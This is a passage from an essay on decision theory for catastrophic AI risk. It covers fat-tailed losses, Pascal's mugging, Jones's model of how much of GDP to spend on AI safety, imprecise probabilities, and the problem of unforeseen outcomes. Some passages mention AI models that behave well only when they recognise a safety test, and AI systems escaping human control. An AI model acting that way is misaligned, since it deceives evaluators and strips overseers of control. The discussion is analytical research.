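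His better objection is that the theorem leaves out the effects of policy. To decide how much to spend on prevention, people need to know how much it would reduce the risk. If nothing could stop the very largest asteroids, their enormous expected damage would be irrelevant to the budget for asteroid deflection.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, pointed out that Nordhaus used the same utility function in all his models. In his later article, Weitzman called infinity a side show. He agreed that anyone can remove it by capping the loss or cutting off the tail, but the answer then depends on where they put the cap. He tried a cap based on the usual value of a statistical life, which is about 200 years of income. With that cap, if greenhouse gases reached a level that gave a 1-in-20 chance of 10°C of warming, and such warming meant the death of humanity, each person should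 pay about ten years' income to avoid that risk. He admitted that the calculation had serious flaws.

Dietz (2011), in *High Impact, Low Probability*, put fat tails into a climate-economy model. The welfare estimates depended strongly on the tails, though the discount rate could still matter under plausible assumptions. This supports Weitzman's warning about sensitivity to the tails, but not the stronger claim that the tails alone determine the estimates.

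### What carries over to AI

Weitzman's point about learning applies more strongly to AI, since nobody has observed what superhuman AI does to consumption. The shape of the tail matters less, however. Climate economists argue about how bad the damage could get, while most AI forecasters estimate the probability of one outcome, extinction. Consumption can't fall further than that, so the expected loss is finite if people put a finite value on avoiding extinction. The exception would be an outcome much worse than extinction, such as suffering on a vast scale.

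AI could also cause disasters of many sizes short of extinction, and for these the tail does matter. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) models an AI system with a control parameter, such as the computing power available to it. The system causes no harm until the parameter crosses a threshold, when it jumps to a new state in which harm may be very large, so keeping the parameter below the threshold prevents the harm. Perrier also tries to prove that the chance of extreme harm is almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold. The proof fails because it assumes that the extra distance past the threshold needed to cause greater harm shrinks to zero, but then derives a distance that grows.

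In one version of Perrier's example, harm is proportional to the distance past the threshold. If the parameter follows a bell curve, the harm has a thin tail. A sudden jump in behaviour therefore isn't enough to produce a fat tail. Anyone claiming a fat tail would also have to show that the parameter itself often takes extreme values.

Gains from AI may be extreme too, but whether they can offset the risk depends heavily on the utility function. With Weitzman's function, a θ of 2 and a λ of 100, even unlimited wealth would justify only about a 1% risk of extinction, because extra wealth soon adds almost no utility. If utility is logarithmic instead, becoming 1,000 times richer would justify a risk of about 6.5%, and enough wealth would justify any risk short of certainty.

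Longer life changes the answer more than money does. Someone who values every year equally would break even on a 50% risk of immediate death if survivors lived twice as long. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports a similar result from Jones's earlier work, that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. If the expected gains and the expected losses were both infinite, expected value would give no answer, because infinity minus infinity is undefined.

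### Pascal's mugging

Finite stakes can cause nearly the same trouble as infinite ones. Suppose a stranger asks for $100 and promises to use magical powers to save a million lives. You refuse, so the stranger raises the promise to 10³⁰ lives. If you give the new promise even a 1-in-10²⁰ chance of being true, paying saves an expected 10 billion lives, more than are alive today. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. If your probability falls more slowly than the promise grows, as it does in a fat-tailed distribution, a large enough promise will make paying the choice with the higher expected value.

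Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it ranks a tiny chance of a big enough prize above any certain good, however tiny the chance and however large the good. Maximising expected value is fanatical if value has no upper limit. Weitzman comes close to this problem with a policymaker who gives equal credence to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model. He says the policymaker should lean towards the fat-tailed advice, as a homeowner would when one adviser recommends fire insurance and another doesn't. That is sensible when the fat-tailed model has a 50% chance of being right, but if the chance were one in a trillion, the same reasoning would let anyone determine the decision by inventing a model with large enough stakes.

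One response is to put a limit on utility. Suppose the utility of saving n lives is n/(n + 10 billion), which can never exceed 1. The mugger's promise is then worth almost nothing at odds of 1 in 10²⁰. But anyone with this utility function would rather save a trillion lives for certain than take a 99% chance of saving a quadrillion, a thousand times as many. The result is stranger if the limit applies to all the lives in the universe, because whether to protect humanity would then depend on how many people live elsewhere. Saving 10 billion people adds 0.5 to utility if nobody else exists, but only about 0.0001 if a trillion people already live in distant galaxies.

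The other option is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, such as one in a million. A laboratory could then run 10,000 experiments, each with a 1-in-2-million chance of killing everyone, and ignore all of these risks, though together they come to about 0.5%. Adding up the risks before applying the cut-off would help, but the answer would then depend on which experiments count as one decision. Weitzman objects that a probability being small and imprecise is no reason to treat it as exactly zero.

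The two approaches also differ in how much of the standard theory they give up. Bounded utility satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so it changes only an assumption about what people value. A cut-off is a new decision rule. It breaks the third condition, because mixing each of two gambles with the same other gamble can push the difference between them below the cut-off.

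Most estimates of extinction risk from AI are far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is a risk that people would insure against. The probabilities become tiny when someone asks whether one small donation will prevent extinction, and the stakes become vast when the calculation includes trillions of people who might live in the future. A government setting a national budget can avoid both problems, at least at first, by considering only large sums and people already alive.

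### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones notes that American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. He also cites Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

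In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. There is a single chance of extinction at the end of a period of T years. If people spend a share s of GDP every year until then, the chance of extinction is:

δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)].

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones's central values are a risk of 1%, a period of ten years, and one half for both φ and ξ. The best policy is to spend until the expected value of the life saved by the last dollar equals the value of consuming that dollar.

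With those values, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year. Over ten years, this spending totals 1.58 times annual GDP, removes two-thirds of the removable risk, and lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change to the central case | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
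| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5 |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the best level was at least 1% in 86.5% of the simulations.

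The 65% depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it isn't the probability that a government should spend that much. A government also can't know which simulation describes the real world, so it has to choose one amount for all of them. With a ten-year period and his other ranges, his formulas put that amount at about 12% of GDP. This is more than the average of 8.1% because spending too little when money would have worked well does more harm than wasting some when it wouldn't.

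Jones gets finite answers from ordinary expected utility, with a θ of 2 and essentially the same utility function as Weitzman, because he fixes the value of a life at about 180 years of consumption and leaves out future generations. If his formula counted a hundred future people for every person now alive, the best spending would be about 68% of GDP. With a million, it would be about 99%. The dependence on λ that worried Weitzman remains, but Jones sets λ to a value that governments already use.

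ξ, which measures how effectively spending reduces the danger, has the least evidence of any input, because nobody has spent anything close to a year's GDP on AI safety. Jones also assumes that spending can never make the danger worse. If money were a fifth as effective as in the central case, the best amount to spend would be zero. His model takes the development of AI as given, so the result can't be used to decide whether AI should be developed.

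The other weak input is the risk. With his other central values unchanged, spending nothing is best if the ten-year risk is below about 0.24%. The forecasting tournament's estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. If the risk is spread evenly over the years from 2022 to 2100, the experts' 3% is about 0.38% a decade, which would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, while the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.05% a decade, which would justify no spending.

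## Should beliefs be ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers?

If someone sees no good reason to prefer the experts' estimate of extinction risk, the superforecasters' estimate or any average of the two, they might say the evidence supports a range of probabilities rather than any single number within it. Philosophers call such a belief an imprecise probability.

The idea dates back to at least 1921, when the economist John Maynard Keynes denied that anyone could give a number to every probability (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Historical appendix*).

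### How ranges work

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a model in which a belief is a set of probability distributions. The set is like a committee whose members each hold ordinary, precise beliefs and update them on new evidence by Bayes' rule. Suppose the members put the chance of an accident between 5% and 30%, and then see a warning sign that is three times as likely if an accident is coming as if one isn't. The lowest estimate rises to about 14% and the highest to about 56%.

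The standard motivation for using ranges is a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red marble than a blue one. Many would also rather bet that the marble is not red than that it is not blue. Both times they choose the bet whose odds they know, but no single probability for blue fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies that it is less likely.

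A range of probabilities fits them easily. The probability of blue runs from 0 to 2/3, so in the worst case a bet on blue has no chance of winning, while a bet on red always has a 1/3 chance. A bet on "not blue" has a 1/3 chance in the worst case, while a bet on "not red" always has a 2/3 chance.

The puzzle is weaker evidence for probability ranges than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which fewer people than expected chose this way. It also cites a rival explanation, that people suspect that anyone who offers a bet on unknown odds has rigged it. A model with precise probabilities can include that suspicion.

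### Choosing with a range

Suppose a safety policy costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100 that has a probability p between 0.05 and 0.30. The policy's net expected value is 100p − 10, which ranges from −5 to +20, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

| Rule | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint: use the middle of each range | +7.5 against 0 | Adopt the policy |
| Worst case: pick the option with the best lowest value | −5 against 0 | Reject the policy |
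| Maximality: exclude an option only if another beats it on every distribution | Each option is better on some distributions | Either is permitted |

The worst-case verdict depends on whether the analyst counts gains over doing nothing, as in the table, or total losses. In total losses, the policy loses 10 for certain, while doing nothing loses between 5 and 30. The largest possible loss now comes from doing nothing, so an analyst using the same rule would adopt the policy. The other two verdicts stay the same.

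Maximality can permit options that no distribution recommends. For example, a half-sized policy that costs 6 and averts half the loss has a net value of 50p − 6. It beats doing nothing if p is above 0.12 and the full policy if p is below 0.08, so maximality allows it. But it is never the best of the three options. Tossing a coin between the full policy and doing nothing is worth 50p − 5, which is 1 more than the half-sized policy whatever p is. A stricter rule, which Chandler calls E-admissibility in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, permits only options that are best on at least one distribution, so it excludes the half-sized policy.

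### The case for ranges

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) rejects ranges but gives an example in their favour. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and an onlooker has to estimate the chance that the next object will be toothpaste. No statistics apply, and 54% seems no better supported than 18% or 91%. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the evidence is too thin.

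Someone who wants a single number could treat all the possibilities as equally likely, but the answer then depends on how they describe the possibilities. Suppose a forecaster knows only that AI software will take between one and two years to double in efficiency. If every length of time in that range is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the doubling takes less than 18 months. The forecaster could equally well describe the same range as a speed of between half a doubling and one doubling a year. If every speed is equally likely, the chance that the doubling takes less than 18 months is 67%. Chandler uses this kind of conflict to argue that no single distribution can represent having no opinion. A set containing every distribution can represent it.

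The forecaster could also put weights on the numbers in a range and take the weighted average. That works if there is evidence for the weights. Otherwise, the forecaster is just choosing the weights arbitrarily instead of the probability.

A single number also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and a coin that nobody has tossed may both get 50%. The usual reply is that new evidence will change the two estimates by different amounts. Someone who starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely will move from 50% to 67% after one head from the untested coin, but only to 50.5% after another head from the tested one. This is a good reply, but it gives no reason to prefer betting on the tested coin today, as many people would.

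Even precise probabilities can combine to give only a range. If two steps towards a catastrophe each have a 50% chance, and nobody knows how they are related, the chance of both is anywhere from 0 to 50%. Multiplying the two chances to get 25% assumes that the steps are independent.

### When evidence widens a range

Learning something can make a range wider, which philosophers call dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Roger White. White knows whether a statement is true, but you have no idea. He writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, with the true one on the heads side, and paints over the coin's markings so you can't tell which side is heads. He tosses the coin, and it lands with the statement showing, so it landed heads if the statement is true and tails if it is false. Your probability for heads was exactly 50%,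 but now it must match your probability for the statement, which runs from 0 to 100%. Your range would have widened in the same way if the denial had shown.

Defenders reply that each member of the committee has updated correctly. People who agreed that the coin was fair but disagreed about the statement would disagree about heads after seeing the coin, and none of them would be mistaken. This explains why the range widens, but the practical problem remains. Suppose you can bet on heads, winning $15 or losing $10. Before you look at the coin, the bet is worth $2.50. Afterwards, its worst case is a loss of $10, so under the worst-case rule you would refuse it. Following that rule, you should pay up to $2.50 not to look.

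The opposite problem is a range that never changes. Ordinary evidence can't narrow a range that runs from 0 to 100%, because the probabilities at the extremes stay there and the others still fill the space between them. Most defenders of ranges answer that nobody should start with one that wide. If the range runs from 1% to 99%, evidence that is 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false narrows it to between about 50% and 99.99%. But the conclusion then depends heavily on where the range began.

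### Elga's bets

A stronger objection concerns choices made in sequence. Elga offers two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains $5 whatever the weather. Suppose your probability of rain runs from 10% to 80%. The expected value of Bet A then runs from −$5 to +$12.50, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to +$10. Under maximality, you may refuse each bet, so you may refuse both and give up a certain $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that. Nobody with a single probability would refuse both bets.

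The same weakness makes a money pump possible. Maximality permits an official to pay 1 unit of money for the safety policy, since the policy could be worth 20, and then to give the policy up for nothing, since it could be worth −5. After both trades, the official is 1 unit poorer.

Neither argument proves that ranges cause losses, because maximality permits these choices without requiring them. Someone who can see both bets coming can take both. Elga considers a rule that anyone who refuses Bet A must accept Bet B. He objects that, for someone who cares only about money, Bet B has the same possible payoffs whether or not Bet A was offered, so refusing Bet A can't be a reason to accept Bet B. The midpoint rule would make refusing both bets irrational, but it treats a range of 10% to 80% much like an exact 45%, which defeats the purpose of having a range.

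The worst-case rule does better than Elga first thought. Someone who follows it and looks ahead will see that if they refuse Bet A, they will also refuse Bet B and gain nothing. If they accept Bet A, they will also accept Bet B, because Bet A alone could have an expected value of −$5, while the two bets together guarantee $5. So they accept both. Chandler proves that people who follow the rule will accept at least one of the bets, whatever their range, if they are sure they will remember their first choice, keep the same beliefs and choose rationally later. Sahlin and Weirich's *Unsharp sharpness* also defends the rule against Elga's argument. Elga conceded the point in his 2012 *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, but noted that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information, as in the painted-coin example.

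Chandler's proof doesn't save maximality. Defenders of maximality still have to deny that refusing both bets is always irrational, as Bradley and Steele (2014) do in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, arguing that Elga's assumptions are too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a similar argument would rule out any two goods that a person can't rank, such as two very different careers, and so proves too much. That objection seems right about careers but is less convincing about Elga's bets, where all the outcomes are in dollars and a better pair of choices is easy to see.

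### Where should the range end?

If 17% is arbitrary, so is a range that starts at exactly 5%. Defenders of ranges can accept this if they follow Lyon (2017) in treating ranges as models of vague beliefs, which have no exact ends. The ends also matter less often than they seem to. For example, the safety policy breaks even at a probability of 10%, so moving the lower end from 5% to 4% doesn't change whether to adopt it.

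When one end of the range is near the break-even point, a small change in that end can change what maximality recommends. If the range runs from 11% to 30%, maximality requires the policy, but if the range runs from 9% to 30%, maximality permits either choice. In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) objects that a single outlying distribution can override all the others. He proposes measuring how strongly the range favours an option instead. One version divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges by half their combined width. This gives 7.5/12.5, or 0.6, in favour of adopting the safety policy.

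Midpoints have a fault of their own, which Jesse Clifton, a judge of the competition that Vinding entered, pointed out. Adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse the ranking. Vinding gives an example with four distributions:

| Option | Expected value on each distribution | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| A plus background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
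| B plus background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

The background is worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 on the four distributions, whichever option the person chooses. A ranks above B until the background is included, which reverses the order. Vinding replies that such reversals occur only where maximality gives no ranking, and that an imperfect ranking may be better than none. But a planner can rarely list every background consequence, so it would be hard to know whether the ranking had already reversed.

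### Decisions about advanced AI

Critics say that rules for making decisions with ranges give too little guidance, and this matters most for people trying to improve the very long-term future. Many of these people belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* argues that maximality is hard to reconcile with many of the movement's rankings of causes, because the indirect effects of any action are so important and so hard to foresee. Anthony DiGiovanni goes further and argues that people are unaware of so many possible outcomes that they can't rank any two actions by their effects on the whole future. In a comment on *Announcing cluelessness critiques competition* (2026), he says that people who pick one precise probability over many others do so "for no reason".

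In Clifton's example, staying in a job at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice under one probability distribution, while under another it would be terrible, and leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development would be better. A small piece of evidence wouldn't settle the matter. DiGiovanni imagines someone who can't say whether a pause would raise or lower the risk of extinction, and who then learns that an open letter supporting one has gained 6,000 signatures. If the two sides had been exactly balanced, this news would be enough to decide between them. With a wide range of probabilities it may not be, just as raising the safety policy's value by 1 still leaves it between −4 and +21.

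The competition drew 76 essays in August 2026 (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Elliott Thornley won with an argument like the one about the half-sized policy. He argued that people who use ranges can rule out actions that are not best on any distribution, so they have more guidance than DiGiovanni thinks. Clifton liked the argument but was reluctant to choose an action because it is best on one distribution when it might be terrible on others. The judges reported that no entry had significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni and Mogensen were two of the three judges, so this is weak evidence about the strength of the objections.

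Other critics defended single numbers. Grilo (2026), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, relies on Elga's paper, although Elga's errata weaken it. West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, argues that if people overlook outcomes because they have limited time to think, they face ordinary uncertainty, which precise probabilities suit well. Another critic couldn't imagine being in the position of DiGiovanni's undecided person, arguing that if the cases for and against a pause don't seem equally strong, one must seem stronger, and extra signatures should shift the estimate at least slightly.

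The critics also point out that geopolitical forecasters give precise numbers, and do well, in situations that nobody fully understands. DiGiovanni replies that their record comes from more familiar subjects. He thinks everyday beliefs are imprecise too, but that their ranges are usually narrow enough not to affect the decision. The forecasters' success is evidence against the idea that precise numbers are useless without a theory behind them. But forecasting tournaments require a single number, so good scores can't show that the forecasters' beliefs were precise.

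Governments face a narrower version of the problem if they consider only people alive today. Suppose a government accepts the range between the two groups' estimates, from 0.05% to 0.38% a decade, and keeps Jones's other central values. Maximality then permits it to spend anything from nothing to about 5% of GDP a year. The worst-case rule recommends spending about 5% if the government applies it to total welfare, because the worst case is that the risk is high. If the government applies it to the gain over spending nothing, the worst case is that the money is wasted, so the rule recommends spending nothing. Both versions of the rule would recommend spending something if new evidence raised the low end of the range above about 0.24%, where spending starts to be worthwhile.

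### New mathematics or an extension?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls imprecise probability a slight modification of existing models of belief. This is a fair description as far as beliefs are concerned, because imprecise probability represents them with a set of probability distributions, each of which obeys the ordinary laws of probability. A single probability is the special case in which the set has one member.

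The rules for choosing depart further from standard theory. Maximality violates the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, that a person can compare any two gambles. The worst-case rule satisfies that condition but violates the third, that mixing two gambles with the same other gamble never changes which is better. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on blue and a bet on yellow both have a worst case of 0, so the rule ranks them equally. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a 1/3 chance of winning regardless of the split between blue and yellow, so the rule ranks the mixture above either bet. Anyone who accepts all four conditions for gambles with unknown odds, along with a few technical assumptions, has to choose as if they had a single probability.

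## What if the most important outcomes have not been thought of?

Expected value is a sum over a list of outcomes, so an outcome missing from the list can't affect the answer, however likely or terrible it is. Using a range of probability distributions instead of a single one leaves the same gap, because every distribution in the range covers the same list.

In the 1920s Australians released a moth to eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist facing that choice who considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus. Suppose she sees a 70% chance that it will, which would be 100 units better than uprooting the cactus by hand, and a 30% chance that it will die out, which would be 10 units worse. On average, releasing the moth is then 70 − 3 = 67 units better. But the moth might eat native plants instead. If that has a 10%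 chance and would be 1,000 units worse than uprooting by hand, and the other two chances shrink in proportion, releasing the moth is on average about 40 units worse. More research into the 70% estimate would not have revealed this possibility, and neither would Bayes' rule, which only moves probability between outcomes already on the list. The real moth destroyed the cactus as planned, but some other species that Australians imported to control pests turned out badly.

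Steele and Stefánsson count people as aware of a possibility if they could take it into account in the decision at hand without more evidence or further thought. People can therefore be unaware of something because they have forgotten it, even if it is familiar, or because they lack the concept, as everyone lacked the concept of an electron until the late nineteenth century.

People can also think of an outcome, but too vaguely to value it. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) treats this as equally serious. "AI takes control from humanity" might describe a future in which AI systems cooperate and treat other minds well, or one in which they cause suffering on a vast scale. Someone who cares about all those minds can't give the phrase a single value without deciding how likely each version is.

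This kind of partial awareness is hard to represent mathematically. In 1998 Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved that, under some plausible conditions, a standard list of complete possible worlds can't describe a person who knows some things and is unaware of others. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) avoids this result by slightly weakening one of the conditions. In its model, a person can be aware of a coarse description but not of the more detailed ones it covers.

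### A place for "something else"

The simplest fix is to add a catch-all outcome that covers everything not on the list. The conservationist might give it a probability of 10%, based on how often earlier introductions of species had surprised people. That leaves 63% for the moth eating the cactus and 27% for it dying out, which together contribute 60.3 units to the expected value. Releasing the moth is worthwhile if "something else" is worth more than −603 units on average, but she has no obvious way to tell whether it is.

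Steele and Stefánsson object to defining the catch-all as every other way the world might be. To understand that definition, the conservationist would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, which she lacks. They also want a theory that covers people who don't suspect they are missing anything.

Steele and Stefánsson do accept a more modest catch-all for possibilities that a person thinks they may have left out, because people can learn which situations tend to surprise them. One example is cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, whose effects even its supporters admit they can't fully predict. Steele and Stefánsson argue that a surprise discovery can change beliefs in radical and unpredictable ways. They think the effects of expecting a discovery are more predictable, and that a fairly small extension of standard theory can handle them.

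### Keeping the old odds

Once a person discovers a new possibility, they have to give it a probability. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called "reverse Bayesianism", under which the old possibilities keep their relative odds. The conservationist started with 70% and 30%, or odds of 7 to 3. If she gives damage to native plants 10%, the others fall to 63% and 27%, and their odds stay at 7 to 3. The rule gets its name because it runs Bayes' rule backwards. If she later ruled out damage to native plants, ordinary updating would take her back to 70% and 30%.

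The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new outcome should get, and her decision depends on that probability. With the same losses, releasing the moth is worthwhile if the chance of damage to native plants is below about 6.3%.

Steele and Stefánsson offer counterexamples to the rule and defend only a restricted version. The rule fails when the new possibility is relevant to which of the old ones is true. Suppose an inspector thinks an AI model is equally likely to be well behaved or badly behaved, and gives it a safety test. A well-behaved model always passes and a badly behaved one passes 5% of the time, so a pass makes the odds 20 to 1 that the model is well behaved. Then a colleague points out that a model might recognise the test and behave well only while taking it, which the inspector had never considered. If half of badly behaved models would do this, their pass rate rises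 to 52.5%, and the odds fall to about 1.9 to 1. Reverse Bayesianism would wrongly keep them at 20 to 1.

### DiGiovanni's argument

DiGiovanni thinks that no such repair is enough for impartial altruists, who want to do the most good for everyone their actions affect, wherever and whenever they live. In June 2026 he restated his argument as three premises.

Under the normative premise, altruists should prefer one action to another because of its consequences only if they have reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give that action the higher expected value. An action doesn't meet this standard just because it looks good by some rule of thumb.

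According to the conceptual premise, altruists can't meet this standard if their picture of the consequences is too coarse. They then have no grounds for expecting one action's idealised value to be higher than, lower than or equal to the other's. The actions are incomparable, and a precise number or a best guess would be arbitrary.

The empirical premise is that everyone's picture is that coarse for every pair of actions. If all three premises are true, an impartial altruist has no justified preference between any two actions. DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that all actions are equally good, since calling them equal would also be a comparison.

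To model this, he divides each vague outcome into more detailed versions, gives each version a value, and uses a set of probability distributions over them. As under maximality, one action is better than another only if every distribution agrees. His main example is work on AI control, which tries to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have bad goals. He measures its effect by how it changes the chances of four long-term futures:

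| Who settles space | Change in probability | Value on one estimate | Value on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that has escaped human control | −2 percentage points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent people | +1 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent people | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Any other future | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| **Effect of the work** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

The two estimates differ only in the value of a future run by benevolent people. The work is beneficial if that value exceeds 1.42, and DiGiovanni's range for it is 0.2 to 2.

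He calls his ranges wild guesses, so the example illustrates the argument without showing that the empirical premise is true. Under the second estimate, a future run by benevolent people is also worth less than a third of one run by AI that has escaped human control. DiGiovanni includes such values because AI systems might reflect more carefully or cooperate better than people. Someone who can justify ruling that out doesn't get a negative result from this pair of estimates. But the probabilities are uncertain too, because control research might make companies complacent about AI with bad goals and so increase the chance that AI escapes control.

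### Why superintelligence is a hard case

DiGiovanni trusts intuition where people understand how their actions produce effects and have often succeeded in similar cases. Someone eating a sandwich doesn't need to list every way it might kill them, because they know roughly how food affects the body and have eaten many sandwiches before.

The development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, meets neither condition. Its effects may depend on how AI systems acquire their values, how they compete with one another, and whether someone can permanently lock in their own values. People have almost no feedback on their ideas about these. It doesn't help much that the critical events may be only a few years away. DiGiovanni argues that if AI packs a century of change into those years, planners today know as little about them as people in 1900 knew about the century ahead.

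He also thinks the record of trying to improve the far future is poor. Early warnings about AGI may have encouraged people to found the companies now building it, and writing about AIs that have bad goals is now in the text that models learn from. He takes another example from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who imagine an altruist in the Middle Ages. This person, not knowing what science would achieve, might have tried to improve the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence.

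These cases show that an overlooked consideration can turn a good plan into a bad one, but not how often it happens. People remember reversals because they are surprising, and DiGiovanni doesn't count the plans that still look good. He suggests a useful test: comparing how well forecasting methods work in fields where such discoveries are common and in fields where they are rare.

### Cancelling out, intuition and rules of thumb

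Many of the replies appeared in essays for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). An older reply is that unknown effects cancel out, because nobody has reason to think they favour one action over another. DiGiovanni answers that they no longer cancel out once someone discovers one of them. For example, campaigning for the welfare of digital minds might look harmless until someone points out that public sympathy could help a dangerous AI take power.

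That answer is weak by itself, because a forecaster can give an untested coin a 50% chance of heads and change the figure after one toss without having been wrong to start at 50%. DiGiovanni argues more convincingly that not knowing which way the unknown effects lean is no evidence that they balance exactly. People tend to think of possibilities that interest them or that their friends discuss, so the possibilities they miss may well lean one way. Whether to treat that lean as zero on average is the old dispute over whether to assign a single probability of heads to a coin of unknown bias.

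Other critics say that intuitions about overall effects need only be slightly better than chance, like those of good forecasters. DiGiovanni doubts that forecasters' success on more familiar subjects carries over to overall effects. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy did not show which long-term estimates to trust. DiGiovanni adds that a slight advantage can't settle a choice between incomparable actions, just as the open letter's extra signatures couldn't.

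In *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, West points out that a new argument often relies only on facts the listener already knew. Hearing it is like being given the result of a calculation you hadn't done. This account fits a homebuyer who forgets about interest rates better than it fits early industrialists, who had no idea that burning coal could warm the planet.

Rules of thumb might work even when we can't foresee the outcomes. An altruist in 1800 who promoted peace and careful reflection would probably have done a lot of good without being able to imagine the next two centuries. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence for promoting peace and reflection now. But the rule worked in a world of human societies on one planet, and he sees little reason to expect it to work in a future where superintelligence settles space. He is even unsure about saving money and doing more research,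 since other donors might, for example, copy the savers and miss an urgent opportunity.

One entrant in the competition proposed education as an exception. The entrant argued that its good effects should tend to last, because education helps people learn more and correct mistakes, and even selfish people try to avoid the worst disasters. A commenter replied that education may help people who want to speed up AI development as much as those trying to make it safe. The entrant answered that this depends on what people learn, and suggested teaching them to recognise their own biases. It is sensible to expect some benefit from this, but the entrant has not yet given a reason to think it would outweigh the effect of faster AI development.

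### Everyday choices and the standard of justification

People never have a complete list of outcomes, even when choosing lunch. Critics say that if this makes choices about the far future unjustifiable, it should make everyday choices unjustifiable too. DiGiovanni replies that the two cases differ in degree. A comparison between options fails when its result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details, and the result usually doesn't depend on them when the choice is about lunch.

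So it matters where comparisons begin to fail. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Buhler (2026) proposes starting with an idealised choice about a button and a catastrophe that is certain to happen, then adding sources of uncertainty and ways for the action to backfire one at a time. The empirical premise covers every pair of actions, so it is false if a preference is still justified once the example is realistic. Buhler doesn't claim to have found such a case.

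Another entrant argued that the normative premise sets too high a standard, since a weak chess player can have a good reason to defend the king without knowing what a grandmaster would do. DiGiovanni replies that altruists need only expect, on balance, that one action would be better, without knowing what their idealised selves would conclude. The chess player meets that standard, because experience shows that defending the king often helps. So the example is a better challenge to the empirical premise, if altruists have any comparable experience to draw on.

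Thornley (2026) argues in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions* that the argument's conclusion can be false even if all its premises are true. He relies on the fact that a coin toss between two actions can beat a third on every distribution even when neither of the two does, which also counted against the half-sized safety policy. An altruist can then justifiably prefer the coin toss to the third action.

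Real actions that a mixture beats are harder to find. Thornley suggested that giving $5 to a charity was one, because no amount of reflection could show that $5 was better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter pointed out that the three amounts might be equally good, and Thornley conceded that his test doesn't work. He fell back on testing whether reflection could ever lead someone to rank the action best, or joint best, of everything they could do, which he admits is much harder to apply.

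Some critics think the conclusion is so implausible that one of the premises must be false, even if nobody can say which. When a commenter asked DiGiovanni whether he really thought nobody could say that donating $100 to an animal charity is better for total welfare than torturing one's family and friends, he said yes. He added that other values, including conscience, still forbid the torture, and that people can't directly perceive which action has better consequences across the whole universe. Anyone who doubts that all three premises are true more than they doubt that the donation is better has a reason to reject the argument.

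### Decisions with nearer aims

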